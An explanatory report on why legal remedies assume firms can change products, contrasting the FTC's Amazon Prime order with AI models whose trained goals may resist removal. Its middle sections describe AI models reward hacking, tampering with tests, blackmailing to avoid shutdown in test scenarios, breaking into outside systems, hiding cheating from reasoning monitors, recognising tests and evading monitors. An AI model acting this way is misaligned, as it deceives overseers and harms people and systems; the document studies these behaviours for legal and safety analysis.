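# Why remedies for exploitative products assume the firm can change the product

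## The four remedies and what each asks a firm to do

An exploitative product is one whose maker profits from a feature that works against users, such as a subscription that is easy to start but hard to cancel. A remedy is anything a law, regulator or court imposes to prevent, end or compensate for the harm. Four kinds are common. A disclosure mandate requires a firm to tell buyers or the public about a risk. A ban forbids a feature, a practice or a whole product. A redress scheme pays money back to people the product has harmed. A duty of care requires a firm to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to others, but lets the firm decide which steps to take.

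These remedies usually work because the firm controls its product. It chose the harmful feature, so it can drop it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do not always have that control. A developer may discover that its model has an unwanted goal, meaning a lasting tendency to pursue outcomes the developer did not intend. (Calling this a goal does not imply that the model is conscious.) The developer may want to remove the goal but not know how. How much the four remedies can still do in that situation depends on what each requires of a firm. Those requirements are easiest to see in a case where the firm could comply at once.

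### The Amazon Prime order

Amazon Prime is a subscription that bundles fast delivery with streaming and other services. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how it sold Prime. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon had tricked millions of people into subscriptions that renewed automatically, and had built a cancellation process meant to stop subscribers from leaving. Amazon called this process "Iliad", after the long Greek epic. Enrolling took one or two clicks, while cancelling, as Quartz reported from the complaint, took four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options. According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, internal documents showed that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process.

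The FTC's most telling allegations are that Amazon employees had developed simpler cancellation designs and that executives did not adopt them. At a meeting in June 2019, one executive allegedly told subordinates not to fix accidental sign-ups unless they could do so without losing subscribers. In December 2020, executives allegedly reversed changes that would have helped. According to one internal memorandum, clarifying the enrolment process would cause a "shock" to business performance. If all this is right, Amazon could have fixed the problem but chose not to because it expected to lose subscribers.

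Those are allegations, and Amazon maintained that the company and its executives "have always followed the law". But before trial, the judge found that two of the executives had the authority to control the screens through which customers enrolled and cancelled, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025). He also found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before it disclosed all the terms. The parties settled on the fourth day of the jury trial, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), and the judge signed the order on 25 September 2025. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

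The order contains three of the four remedies and something close to the fourth.

Its disclosure clauses require Amazon to state, before it takes billing details, that charges will recur, how much they will be and how to stop them. Every sign-up page must show the price and use the word "renews" or a similar one.

The prohibitions bar Amazon from misrepresenting the terms and from charging anyone who has not given express, informed consent. Customers must have a clear way to decline, so Amazon must remove any button that makes them refuse "free shipping" in order to refuse Prime. Amazon may keep selling Prime as long as it follows these rules.

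Repayment comes from a $1.5 billion fund. Amazon also owes a $1 billion civil penalty, which goes to the government. The FTC put the number of affected consumers at about 35 million, so the fund works out to roughly $43 each. Customers who had barely used Prime received up to $51 automatically, while somewhat heavier users had to file a claim. Once Amazon had paid out at least $1 billion, it could keep whatever remained. By September 2026 it had refunded over $845 million, according to the FTC's refund page. A revised order has since raised the cap to $200 per customer, with automatic payments running until April 2027.

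The closest thing in the order to a general duty of care is the clause on cancellation, which requires that the mechanism not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming". The clause sets a standard and leaves the design to Amazon, much as a duty of care would.

Amazon could do all of these things, since its engineers could rewrite a page and its accountants could send the money. After the settlement, the company said it had already changed its processes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Checking compliance is also simple. The District Court's order requires Amazon to keep a digital copy of every enrolment and cancellation screen for five years. It also lets FTC staff pose as customers, so they can click through the process and see whether the forbidden button is still there.

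### Why a trained model is different

An engineer wrote the Prime checkout page, so an engineer can find and delete the lines of code that produce a misleading button. An AI model has no such lines, because its developers write the program that trains it, and training sets its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it behaves. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's results on examples and tasks. If a tendency to pursue an unintended outcome improves those results, training can strengthen it without anyone noticing. The tendency is then spread across many weights, which may also support useful abilities.

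*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. It improved for a while, then began to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge. It took the engineers a long time to see why. Each time the drone had strayed outside, someone had switched it off and carried it back in to start again, so it had learned that leaving the circle was a good way to get closer to the centre. No one had written an instruction to leave that the engineers could simply delete.

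The two lawyers argued that a judge can order a company to take a factor such as race out of a program that predicts reoffending, and that programmers can comply if they wrote the factor in. If the program learned from data to rely on race, or on a stand-in such as the street where a person grew up, the order is much harder to carry out. Making a system "unlearn" something, they warned, "might not even be possible". A court could order the company to pull the system from the market or train a new one from scratch, but the new one might misbehave as well because the results of training are hard to predict.

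Lemley and Casey were writing before today's general-purpose models, with scoring programs and self-driving cars in mind, and they argued from how learning systems work rather than from tests. Developers can now alter a model's behaviour in many ways by further training, but whether this removes a goal or only hides it has to be tested by experiment. The legal difficulty Lemley and Casey identified remains. An order to an AI developer can specify which behaviour must stop, but no one may be able to identify the part of the model that produces it, as the Amazon order could identify the button to remove.

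### Five ways to respond

A developer that faces a remedy, or expects one, can respond in five ways:

1. It can repair the product, which here means changing the weights so that the model no longer has the goal.
2. It can surround the model with outer safeguards, such as filters, instructions, monitoring and limits on access, and leave the weights as they are.
3. It can restrict the model's use, for instance by keeping it away from tasks in which the goal could do serious damage.
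4. It can withdraw the model from sale or stop running it, or never release it at all.
5. It can pay for the harm and carry on.

Only repair requires the developer to know how to remove the goal. Safeguards take a different kind of technical skill, since an engineer can block a harmful action without understanding what in the weights led to it. The other three are business decisions.

The four remedies differ in which of these five responses they can require. A redress scheme requires only payment. A duty of care can require whatever is reasonable in the circumstances, which may include safeguards or restrictions when the firm cannot repair the product. A disclosure mandate alone requires none of the five. New York City, for example, requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and to publish audit results, but Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Comes After Harm?*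 that the law does not require employers to act on those results.

Of the four remedies, bans change the most when a firm cannot change its product. When a court forbade Amazon's misleading buttons, the buttons went but Prime remained. If a court forbids a trained tendency that the developer cannot remove or reliably block, the developer can obey only by withdrawing the whole model. The ban on a feature then becomes a ban on the product, whether or not the judge intended it. Anyone drafting such a ban should know beforehand whether it will remove only the feature or the whole product.

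Firms seldom choose the costlier responses, even those that require no technical discovery. Xiao and colleagues sorted what followed 1,060 recorded incidents of harm from AI. The party responsible made some kind of statement in 51% of them. Only 15% led to any remedy for the people affected, 6% to compensation, and 4% to the end of a product or feature. These figures are rough because the incidents come mostly from news reports, which miss private settlements and quiet fixes, and because a language model did most of the sorting, with 87% accuracy on a sample that people had checked. The incidents also cover AI harms of every kind, many of which did not call for withdrawal. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that a developer that cannot repair its model will turn to the other four responses unprompted.

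### Care, activity and the disagreement about remedies

People who doubt that these remedies suit AI argue that they fail when the firm doesn't know how to fix the model. If nobody knows how to obey an order, it leads to contempt hearings and the model stays the same. A fine is supposed to make the safer design cheaper, so it does nothing if no safer design exists. Lemley and Casey add that punishing designers or owners may make little sense where they did nothing wrongful. Withdrawing the model ends the harm but also everything useful the model did, and a court may reasonably hesitate to order that over one bad tendency.

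Their opponents reply that the firm always chooses whether to build and release a system, and could have considered beforehand that it did not know how to remove a goal from it. Booth (2025), in *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety*, similarly argues that existing American consumer law, properly enforced and strengthened, can push businesses to design and deploy safer systems. She thinks new laws written specifically for AI are hard to draft and easy to evade, and she bases her case partly on practices that older laws have already curbed. Her argument is strongest for conduct like Amazon's, where a safer design exists. When a firm cannot correct a system's goal, her argument applies almost entirely to the decision to deploy the system.

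The two camps are largely talking about different quantities, which economists of accident law call the care level and the activity level. The care level is how carefully someone does an activity, such as how fast and how attentively they drive. The activity level is how much of it they do, such as how many trips they take. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the choice of legal rule can affect the two differently. Under negligence, people who cause harm pay for it only if they failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

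Suppose that driving carefully costs a driver $2 a trip in lost time, and that even a careful trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pedestrian $30,000 of harm. The expected harm is $3, so each trip costs society $5. Suppose also that a trip is worth $4 to the driver. Under negligence, he owes nothing if he hits someone while driving carefully, so the trip costs him only $2 and he goes. Under strict liability, he expects to bear the full $5, so he stays home. Both rules lead him to drive carefully, but only strict liability also deters trips that are worth less to him than they cost society.

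Shavell (2005) states the same point in general form in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be the cost of care per trip, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care, *x\**, minimises *x + p(x)h*. The number of trips is best when the benefit of one more has fallen to *x\* + p(x\*)h*. The driver stops there under strict liability, but under negligence he continues until the benefit has fallen to *x\** alone. The number of excess trips grows with the harm that care cannot prevent. The result assumes that courts can recognise proper care, that the driver can pay what he owes, and that the victim can do nothing to reduce the risk.

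The same is true of firms, partly because of how liability affects prices. In Shavell's example, taxi companies whose drivers are careful owe nothing under negligence, so fares leave out the cost of the accidents that still happen, and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability the companies pay for those accidents, so fares rise and people take fewer taxis.

In these terms, repairing a model or adding safeguards raises the level of care, and restricting or withdrawing it lowers the level of activity. Payment itself does neither, but the prospect of paying can lead a firm to do both. The doubters are right that a developer with no known repair has fewer ways to take care, and no penalty will change that until someone invents a repair. But the developer still controls its level of activity, because it decides whether to release the model, to how many customers and for which tasks.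 Strict liability directly affects those decisions. It is disputed whether negligence also applies to them, because a court might treat the release itself as careless.

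## What a developer can and cannot change in a trained model

How much care a developer can take depends on what it can do to a model that already has an unwanted goal. The developer can go back to an earlier version, train a replacement, train the same model further, try to make it unlearn particular content, or put safeguards around it.

Developers have no dependable way to determine a model's goal from its weights, so they judge success by its behaviour. They test the model many times and measure how often it does the unwanted thing. If that rate falls, the model's goal may have changed, or the model may only have learned to behave differently on that kind of test.

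### Going back to an earlier version

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This softened much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

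Rolling back an update replaces all the weights with a saved copy, so the developer doesn't have to work out which ones caused the problem. The result is also easy to check, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves. OpenAI could have reversed its update without knowing why the model had changed, though it did form an early view of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

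The reversal worked because OpenAI noticed the fault within days and still had a recent version that was better. Before release, the automated tests had shown good results, but none of them measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

When OpenAI returned to the earlier version of GPT-4o, it also lost whatever else the update had improved, such as the use of fresher data. The earlier version was still flattering, though less so. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and afterwards OpenAI said it would refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. When every saved version has the fault to some degree, going back can only undo a recent increase.

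### Training a replacement

A developer can instead change the examples, tasks or scores used in training and train again, either from the beginning or from a saved point. This can alter every weight being retrained. The developer then runs the old and new models through the same tests to see whether the change worked. It is hard to know what to change, because the new model may go wrong too, as Lemley and Casey warned.

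The best-studied cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might tamper with the tests. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in training went on to misbehave in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom recount this finding in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

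The following year, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), they trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The resulting model tried to get around safety monitoring. In simulated security tests, it also attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the version they started from never did. Some of these simulations imitated real incidents, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and the researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training was a plausible contributor to those incidents.

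This is encouraging for retraining, because if the tasks that reward cheating cause the trouble, the developer can repair or drop them and train again. But Qi and colleagues chose tasks whose flaws they already knew. In an ordinary training run someone has to find the flaws first, and the researchers write that the industry has no general solution. A developer may not realise that it should be looking. Their model seemed well behaved whenever a test had no obvious grader and no high score to win by cheating, so it would probably have passed ordinary audits.

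Developers cannot always find the cause of a model's behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept taking signs that it was on the real internet as signs of a simulation, which gave it a reason to carry on. Anthropic looked for the origin of this habit in its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series, but found no definite root cause.

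Anthropic's newer models nevertheless did better. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is still high for such an action. Anthropic thinks changes to its training tasks explain the improvement, and it found some support for this when adding more tasks that teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test. So a developer can improve its next model without fully understanding what was wrong with the last one, but it cannot count on the fault being gone.

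### Training the same model further

Training a finished model further is cheaper than starting again. The developer trains it on new examples, which adjusts its existing weights slightly. The obvious choice is examples of the model behaving well in the situations where it behaved badly.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well this works. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional scenarios designed to tempt them. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

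| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

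Showing the model the reasons behind correct decisions did far more than showing it thousands of the decisions themselves, which did surprisingly little. The most efficient examples were those in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave and why, and the rate rose to 19% when they skipped this step.

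The more important difference appeared outside the three scenarios, in a broader automated audit. Training on temptations that resembled the test lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic sold to the public, shows the same gap. After Anthropic trained it on artificial temptations, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues call such narrow training risky because it makes a fault harder to detect while doing little to correct it in general.

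The researchers also tried teaching principles through documents. They took a version of the model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and trained it on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large, well-made collection of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers usually keep training a model after correcting it.

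These results are the strongest evidence that developers can change a model's character as well as its answers to a test. The researchers acknowledge that they experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models from one company, and that they do not fully understand why some methods work better than others. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

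One reason for caution is that two different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A model that behaves well whenever a grader is watching may have learned to behave well, or it may have learned to please graders. Both goals earn full marks, so training does not favour either. OpenAI describes this possibility in its research on models that pursue whatever they expect a grader to reward, and found that partly trained versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted. An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), showed that when researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave only after a particular cue, the misbehaviour could survive ordinary safety training.

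### When training or testing hides the fault

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. They may therefore be tempted to penalise bad reasoning during training. Google did so by accident in a small training run that did not feed into any product. The scoring system had access to the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on what the model wrote in it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

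Over the training run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that tend to go with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging only by the drop in cheating-related terms would have thought the training was a success.

If those features track the amount of cheating, there were roughly 126 instances at the end for every 100 at the start. Instances the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the scoring system had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run that Google analysed after the fact, not a designed experiment, so the exact figures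 may not carry over to other models, but the training clearly affected the evidence of cheating more than the cheating itself.

A fault can also escape notice if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Unwanted goals could go undetected for the same reason.

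The 30% may also overstate what the newer Claude models would do to a real system, because in the replication of the Mythos 5 incident they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation, and it was wrong. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more willing to admit that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's stated belief that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would act outside one.

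Anthropic's approach suggests how a developer can test better. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence in front of it, and watched whether its actions changed. It also asked the model follow-up questions and examined its internal activity. The model answered inconsistently, admitting possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. In the internal activity, Anthropic found only weak signs that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Together, these methods led Anthropic to withdraw its first account, in which it had largely accepted the model's own explanation.

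### Unlearning particular content

Unlearning aims at something narrower. A developer may want a model to lose private information, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon, without paying to train a new model on data that leaves them out. A common method runs training in reverse. Let *w* be the weights and *L(w)* the model's error on the content in question. Ordinary training takes small steps that make the error smaller:

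*w* → *w* − *η∇L(w)*

Here *∇L(w)* is the direction in which the error grows fastest and *η* is the size of the step. To unlearn the content, the developer changes the minus to a plus, so each step makes the model worse at reproducing it. The developer also has to keep the model good at everything else.

Unlearning often passes the simplest test, which is to ask the model about the content and see whether it still answers correctly. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Carefully designed prompts can bring the content back, and so can further training, even on harmless text that does not contain it. A customer who adapts the model for ordinary work could therefore restore the content by accident.

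Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why further training can bring back content that a model was trained to forget. A model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and these lists vary more in some directions than in others. Existing unlearning methods make most of their changes along the directions of greatest variation, where further training easily reverses them. Their method concentrates on the directions of least variation, and in experiments on three datasets the content was substantially harder to bring back. Unlearning is improving, but a model that resists the attacks researchers have tried may still retain some of the content.

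A developer can make a trained model easier to change by planning ahead. Research on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has studied a way to confine knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules that the developer can switch off. The knowledge has to be separated during training, so the method doesn't help with a model that has already been trained without it.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to goals. Someone who wants a model to forget a book can test it on each passage, but a tendency to cheat can appear in tasks nobody has thought of yet. Cheating also often draws on knowledge the developer wants the model to keep, such as how a scoring program works.

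### Safeguards around the model

Outer safeguards change what reaches the model or what comes out. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt was one, and it took effect sooner than the full reversal. Filters can block dangerous requests and answers. Monitors can watch an agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) and stop it before it does harm. The developer measures a safeguard by the share of harmful actions it catches and how much legitimate work it interrupts.

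Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the incidents it had studied in depth. The models had been running without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is usual in security testing. It found that:

- the filters for cyberattacks on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three;
- the filters that block dangerous actions in its coding products would have blocked two;
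- a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed Mythos 5.

A new system that monitors models live and can block them also caught this kind of behaviour reliably. These results are good, but some of these safeguards came after the incidents, and Anthropic knew what it was looking for.

Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated and that no one was being harmed. The monitor missed the problem because it relied on the model's written reasoning and so made the same mistake. Safeguards that check actions, such as a filter on what an agent sends to other computers, are less vulnerable to this kind of error.

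Safeguards also work only while the developer controls access to the model. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters or train it further.

### How low the rates have gone

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which guards against the narrow improvement that Kutasov and colleagues found. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was supposed to free up storage and deleted a large file that another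 team was still using.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ almost eightfold between models from the same company.

A spread that wide strongly suggests that developers can do a great deal about cheating. It does not show which of their choices made the difference, because Gray Swan compared finished models that also differ in size, age and ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own security tests, in which five OpenAI and Anthropic models each attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs, according to a Chinese report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI attributed the cheating largely to particular training techniques, including those meant to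 make a model behave well, and not to ability alone. It also found that the models did not always admit to cheating when asked.

Every model in Gray Swan's comparison misbehaved in some runs, and even a low rate produces many cases when companies run these systems at scale. If a model misbehaved in 0.4% of runs, half the lowest rate Gray Swan measured, and customers started 10 million runs a day, it would misbehave in 40,000 runs a day.

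The real number could be much smaller. Test scenarios give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and most everyday tasks may not. If only one run in a hundred offers such an opportunity, and the 0.4% applies only to those runs, the total falls from 40,000 to 400 a day. Many cases would also be trivial. Safeguards reduce the number further. One that caught 99% of the 40,000 cases would leave 400, though those might include a disproportionate share of the worst ones.

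A perfect test score would not prove that the misbehaviour is gone either. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows 30,000 cases a day in the original example. Lowering that limit to one case a day would take about 30 million clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are like real ones, which evaluation awareness gives reason to doubt.

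### Reduced, hidden or removed

A developer that reports a lower rate of misbehaviour may have reduced the fault, hidden it or removed it.

Training reduces a fault if the model shows it less often in real use, including in situations unlike those it trained on. The advice training probably did this, because the improvement also appeared in an audit that looked nothing like the training examples. Training hides a fault if it becomes rarer where the developer looks but stays as common elsewhere, as happened with much of the cheating in Google's training run. Training can also partly reduce a fault and partly hide it, as it apparently did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To tell whether a fault has been reduced or hidden, a developer needs tests that differ from the training, that the model does not recognize as tests, and that record what the model does as well as what it writes.

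A fault is removed only if nothing of it remains for a new prompt or further training to bring back. Research on unlearning suggests that a developer can check this by taking the corrected model and a similar model that never had the fault, and giving both a little training that encourages it. If the corrected model picks the fault up faster, some of the fault remained. Kutasov and colleagues trained some of their corrected models further and found that the improvement lasted, but this was a much easier test because the further training also rewarded good behaviour.

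OpenAI came closest to removing a behavior when it rolled back GPT-4o, because the weights it restored had never been through the faulty update. It could have complied in about a day with a court order to remove the flattery that the update added. If the order had covered all flattery, OpenAI could have made the model flatter users less often, but it could not have proved that no flattery remained.

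## Judging a firm's claim that it cannot fix its product

When a court or regulator orders a repair, the firm may answer that it cannot make one. It has a reason to say so whether or not this is true, because the answer may spare it an expensive job, and it usually knows far more about its product than the official who has to judge the answer. "Cannot" also has at least four meanings:

1. Nobody knows how to make the repair.
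2. Somebody knows how, but this firm does not.
3. The firm could make the repair, but thinks it costs too much.
4. The firm could make the repair, but only by losing something it wants to keep, such as a popular feature or a recent gain in ability.

If nobody knows how to fix the product, an order to repair it achieves nothing until someone discovers how. If a rival knows how, the firm can hire the rival's people, license its method or read what it has published. A firm that objects to the cost of the repair, or to what it would lose by making it, is able to obey and is asking the court to excuse it. The firm may be right, since a repair that doubled the price of a useful model to cure a trivial fault would not be worthwhile. But a judge can decide whether the repair is reasonable without first settling what is technically possible.

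### Three ways to check the claim

The quickest check is to compare the firm's product with its rivals' products. Gray Swan found far more cheating in some models than in others, so a developer with one of the highest rates can hardly claim that nobody knows how to make a model cheat less. The developer may not know how itself, or it may have spent its money on other things.

Comparing a product with its rivals can refute a firm's claim that it cannot fix a fault, but it can't establish that claim, because if every product has the fault, perhaps no firm has tried hard to remove it. One of OpenAI's co-founders recalled that the company's biggest worry before it released ChatGPT in November 2022 was that the model made things up. OpenAI released it anyway because its limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual than other available models. Canadian regulators saw this as a sign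 of poor accountability, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), because OpenAI had not established how accurate ChatGPT was about people before releasing it. A firm that compares its product only with rivals' products may have the best one and still not know how much better it could be.

The firm's own records are more informative. A judge can ask when the firm learned of the fault, how many people and how much computing power it assigned to the problem, what its staff tried, and which proposals managers turned down. The FTC's case against Amazon drew on such records. A firm that has spent almost nothing on a repair doesn't know whether it can make one. Heavy spending is weaker evidence that the firm's claim is true, because a firm can spend a great deal on methods its own researchers expect to fail.

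Older and weaker versions of the product can also help test the claim. If one of them lacks the fault, the firm can end the fault by going back to that version, and "cannot" means that it does not want to lose what it has gained since. OpenAI accepted that loss when it restored the earlier GPT-4o. Even if every version has the fault, the differences between them can show how far the firm could reduce it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested how accurately its models answered questions about people without searching the web, and that the scores ran from 15.5% to 70%. So OpenAI could choose to offer a more accurate model, but no model in that group was right more than 70% of the time.

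Together the checks give a rough way to sort one meaning from another:

| What "cannot" means | Rivals' products | The firm's records | Older or weaker versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how | All have the fault | Serious attempts that failed | Have the fault too |
| This firm does not know how | At least one lacks it | Few attempts, or poor ones | Usually have the fault too |
| It costs too much | Some may lack it, at a higher price | A workable repair, costed and shelved | May tell us little |
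| The firm would lose something | Some may lack it, and lack the feature too | Trial versions that managers rejected | At least one lacks it |

The rows can overlap, and a firm may mean one thing by "cannot fix" when it describes its weights and another when it describes its safeguards. All three checks also depend on measuring the fault reliably.

### Refusing the excuse

The law can make such a claim irrelevant. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, gives people the right to have inaccurate information about them corrected, with no exception for firms that find correction technically difficult.

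ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Schrems asked OpenAI to stop this, and OpenAI told him it was impossible, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). OpenAI offered to block answers, but the block would have covered everything about him, not just his date of birth. In April 2024 noyb, a campaign group Schrems founded, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed "public figure". Schrems confirmed to Fortune that he was that person.

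OpenAI was using "cannot" in two senses. Nobody knew how to reliably correct a single date in the model's weights, because a model does not store dates as a database does. OpenAI could keep the wrong date out of ChatGPT's answers, but only by also removing all other information about the man from them.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, had already set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. In May 2024 the taskforce reported that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The taskforce thought OpenAI's warnings to users were helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). It also noticed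 that OpenAI steered people who asked for a correction towards requesting erasure instead, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

Read strictly, the taskforce's sentence would require a developer that cannot correct its model to stop using it. But the taskforce was giving preliminary views, not deciding a case, and the GDPR is less absolute. Its accuracy principle requires a firm to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so a developer could argue that a well-made block is enough. The GDPR also requires firms to build data protection into a system when they design it, which weakens the excuse of a developer that chose a design it knew it could not correct.

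A second complaint concerned a much more serious error than a wrong birth date. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer gave his real home town and the right number and sex of his children. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) asked for a fine and for an order requiring OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until it produced accurate results about him. By then ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to recur.

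Neither complaint has led to a reported decision. Both went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. Schrems's complaint reached the commission's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending about 19 months after it was filed. noyb listed Holmen's as pending after 20 months, in about November 2026. A preliminary question could also decide both complaints. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), ask whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and suggest that this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If it is not personal data, the accuracy principle doesn't apply and nobody has to decide what OpenAI could correct. The story about Holmen read like a news report, so it would probably count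 as factual under that test.

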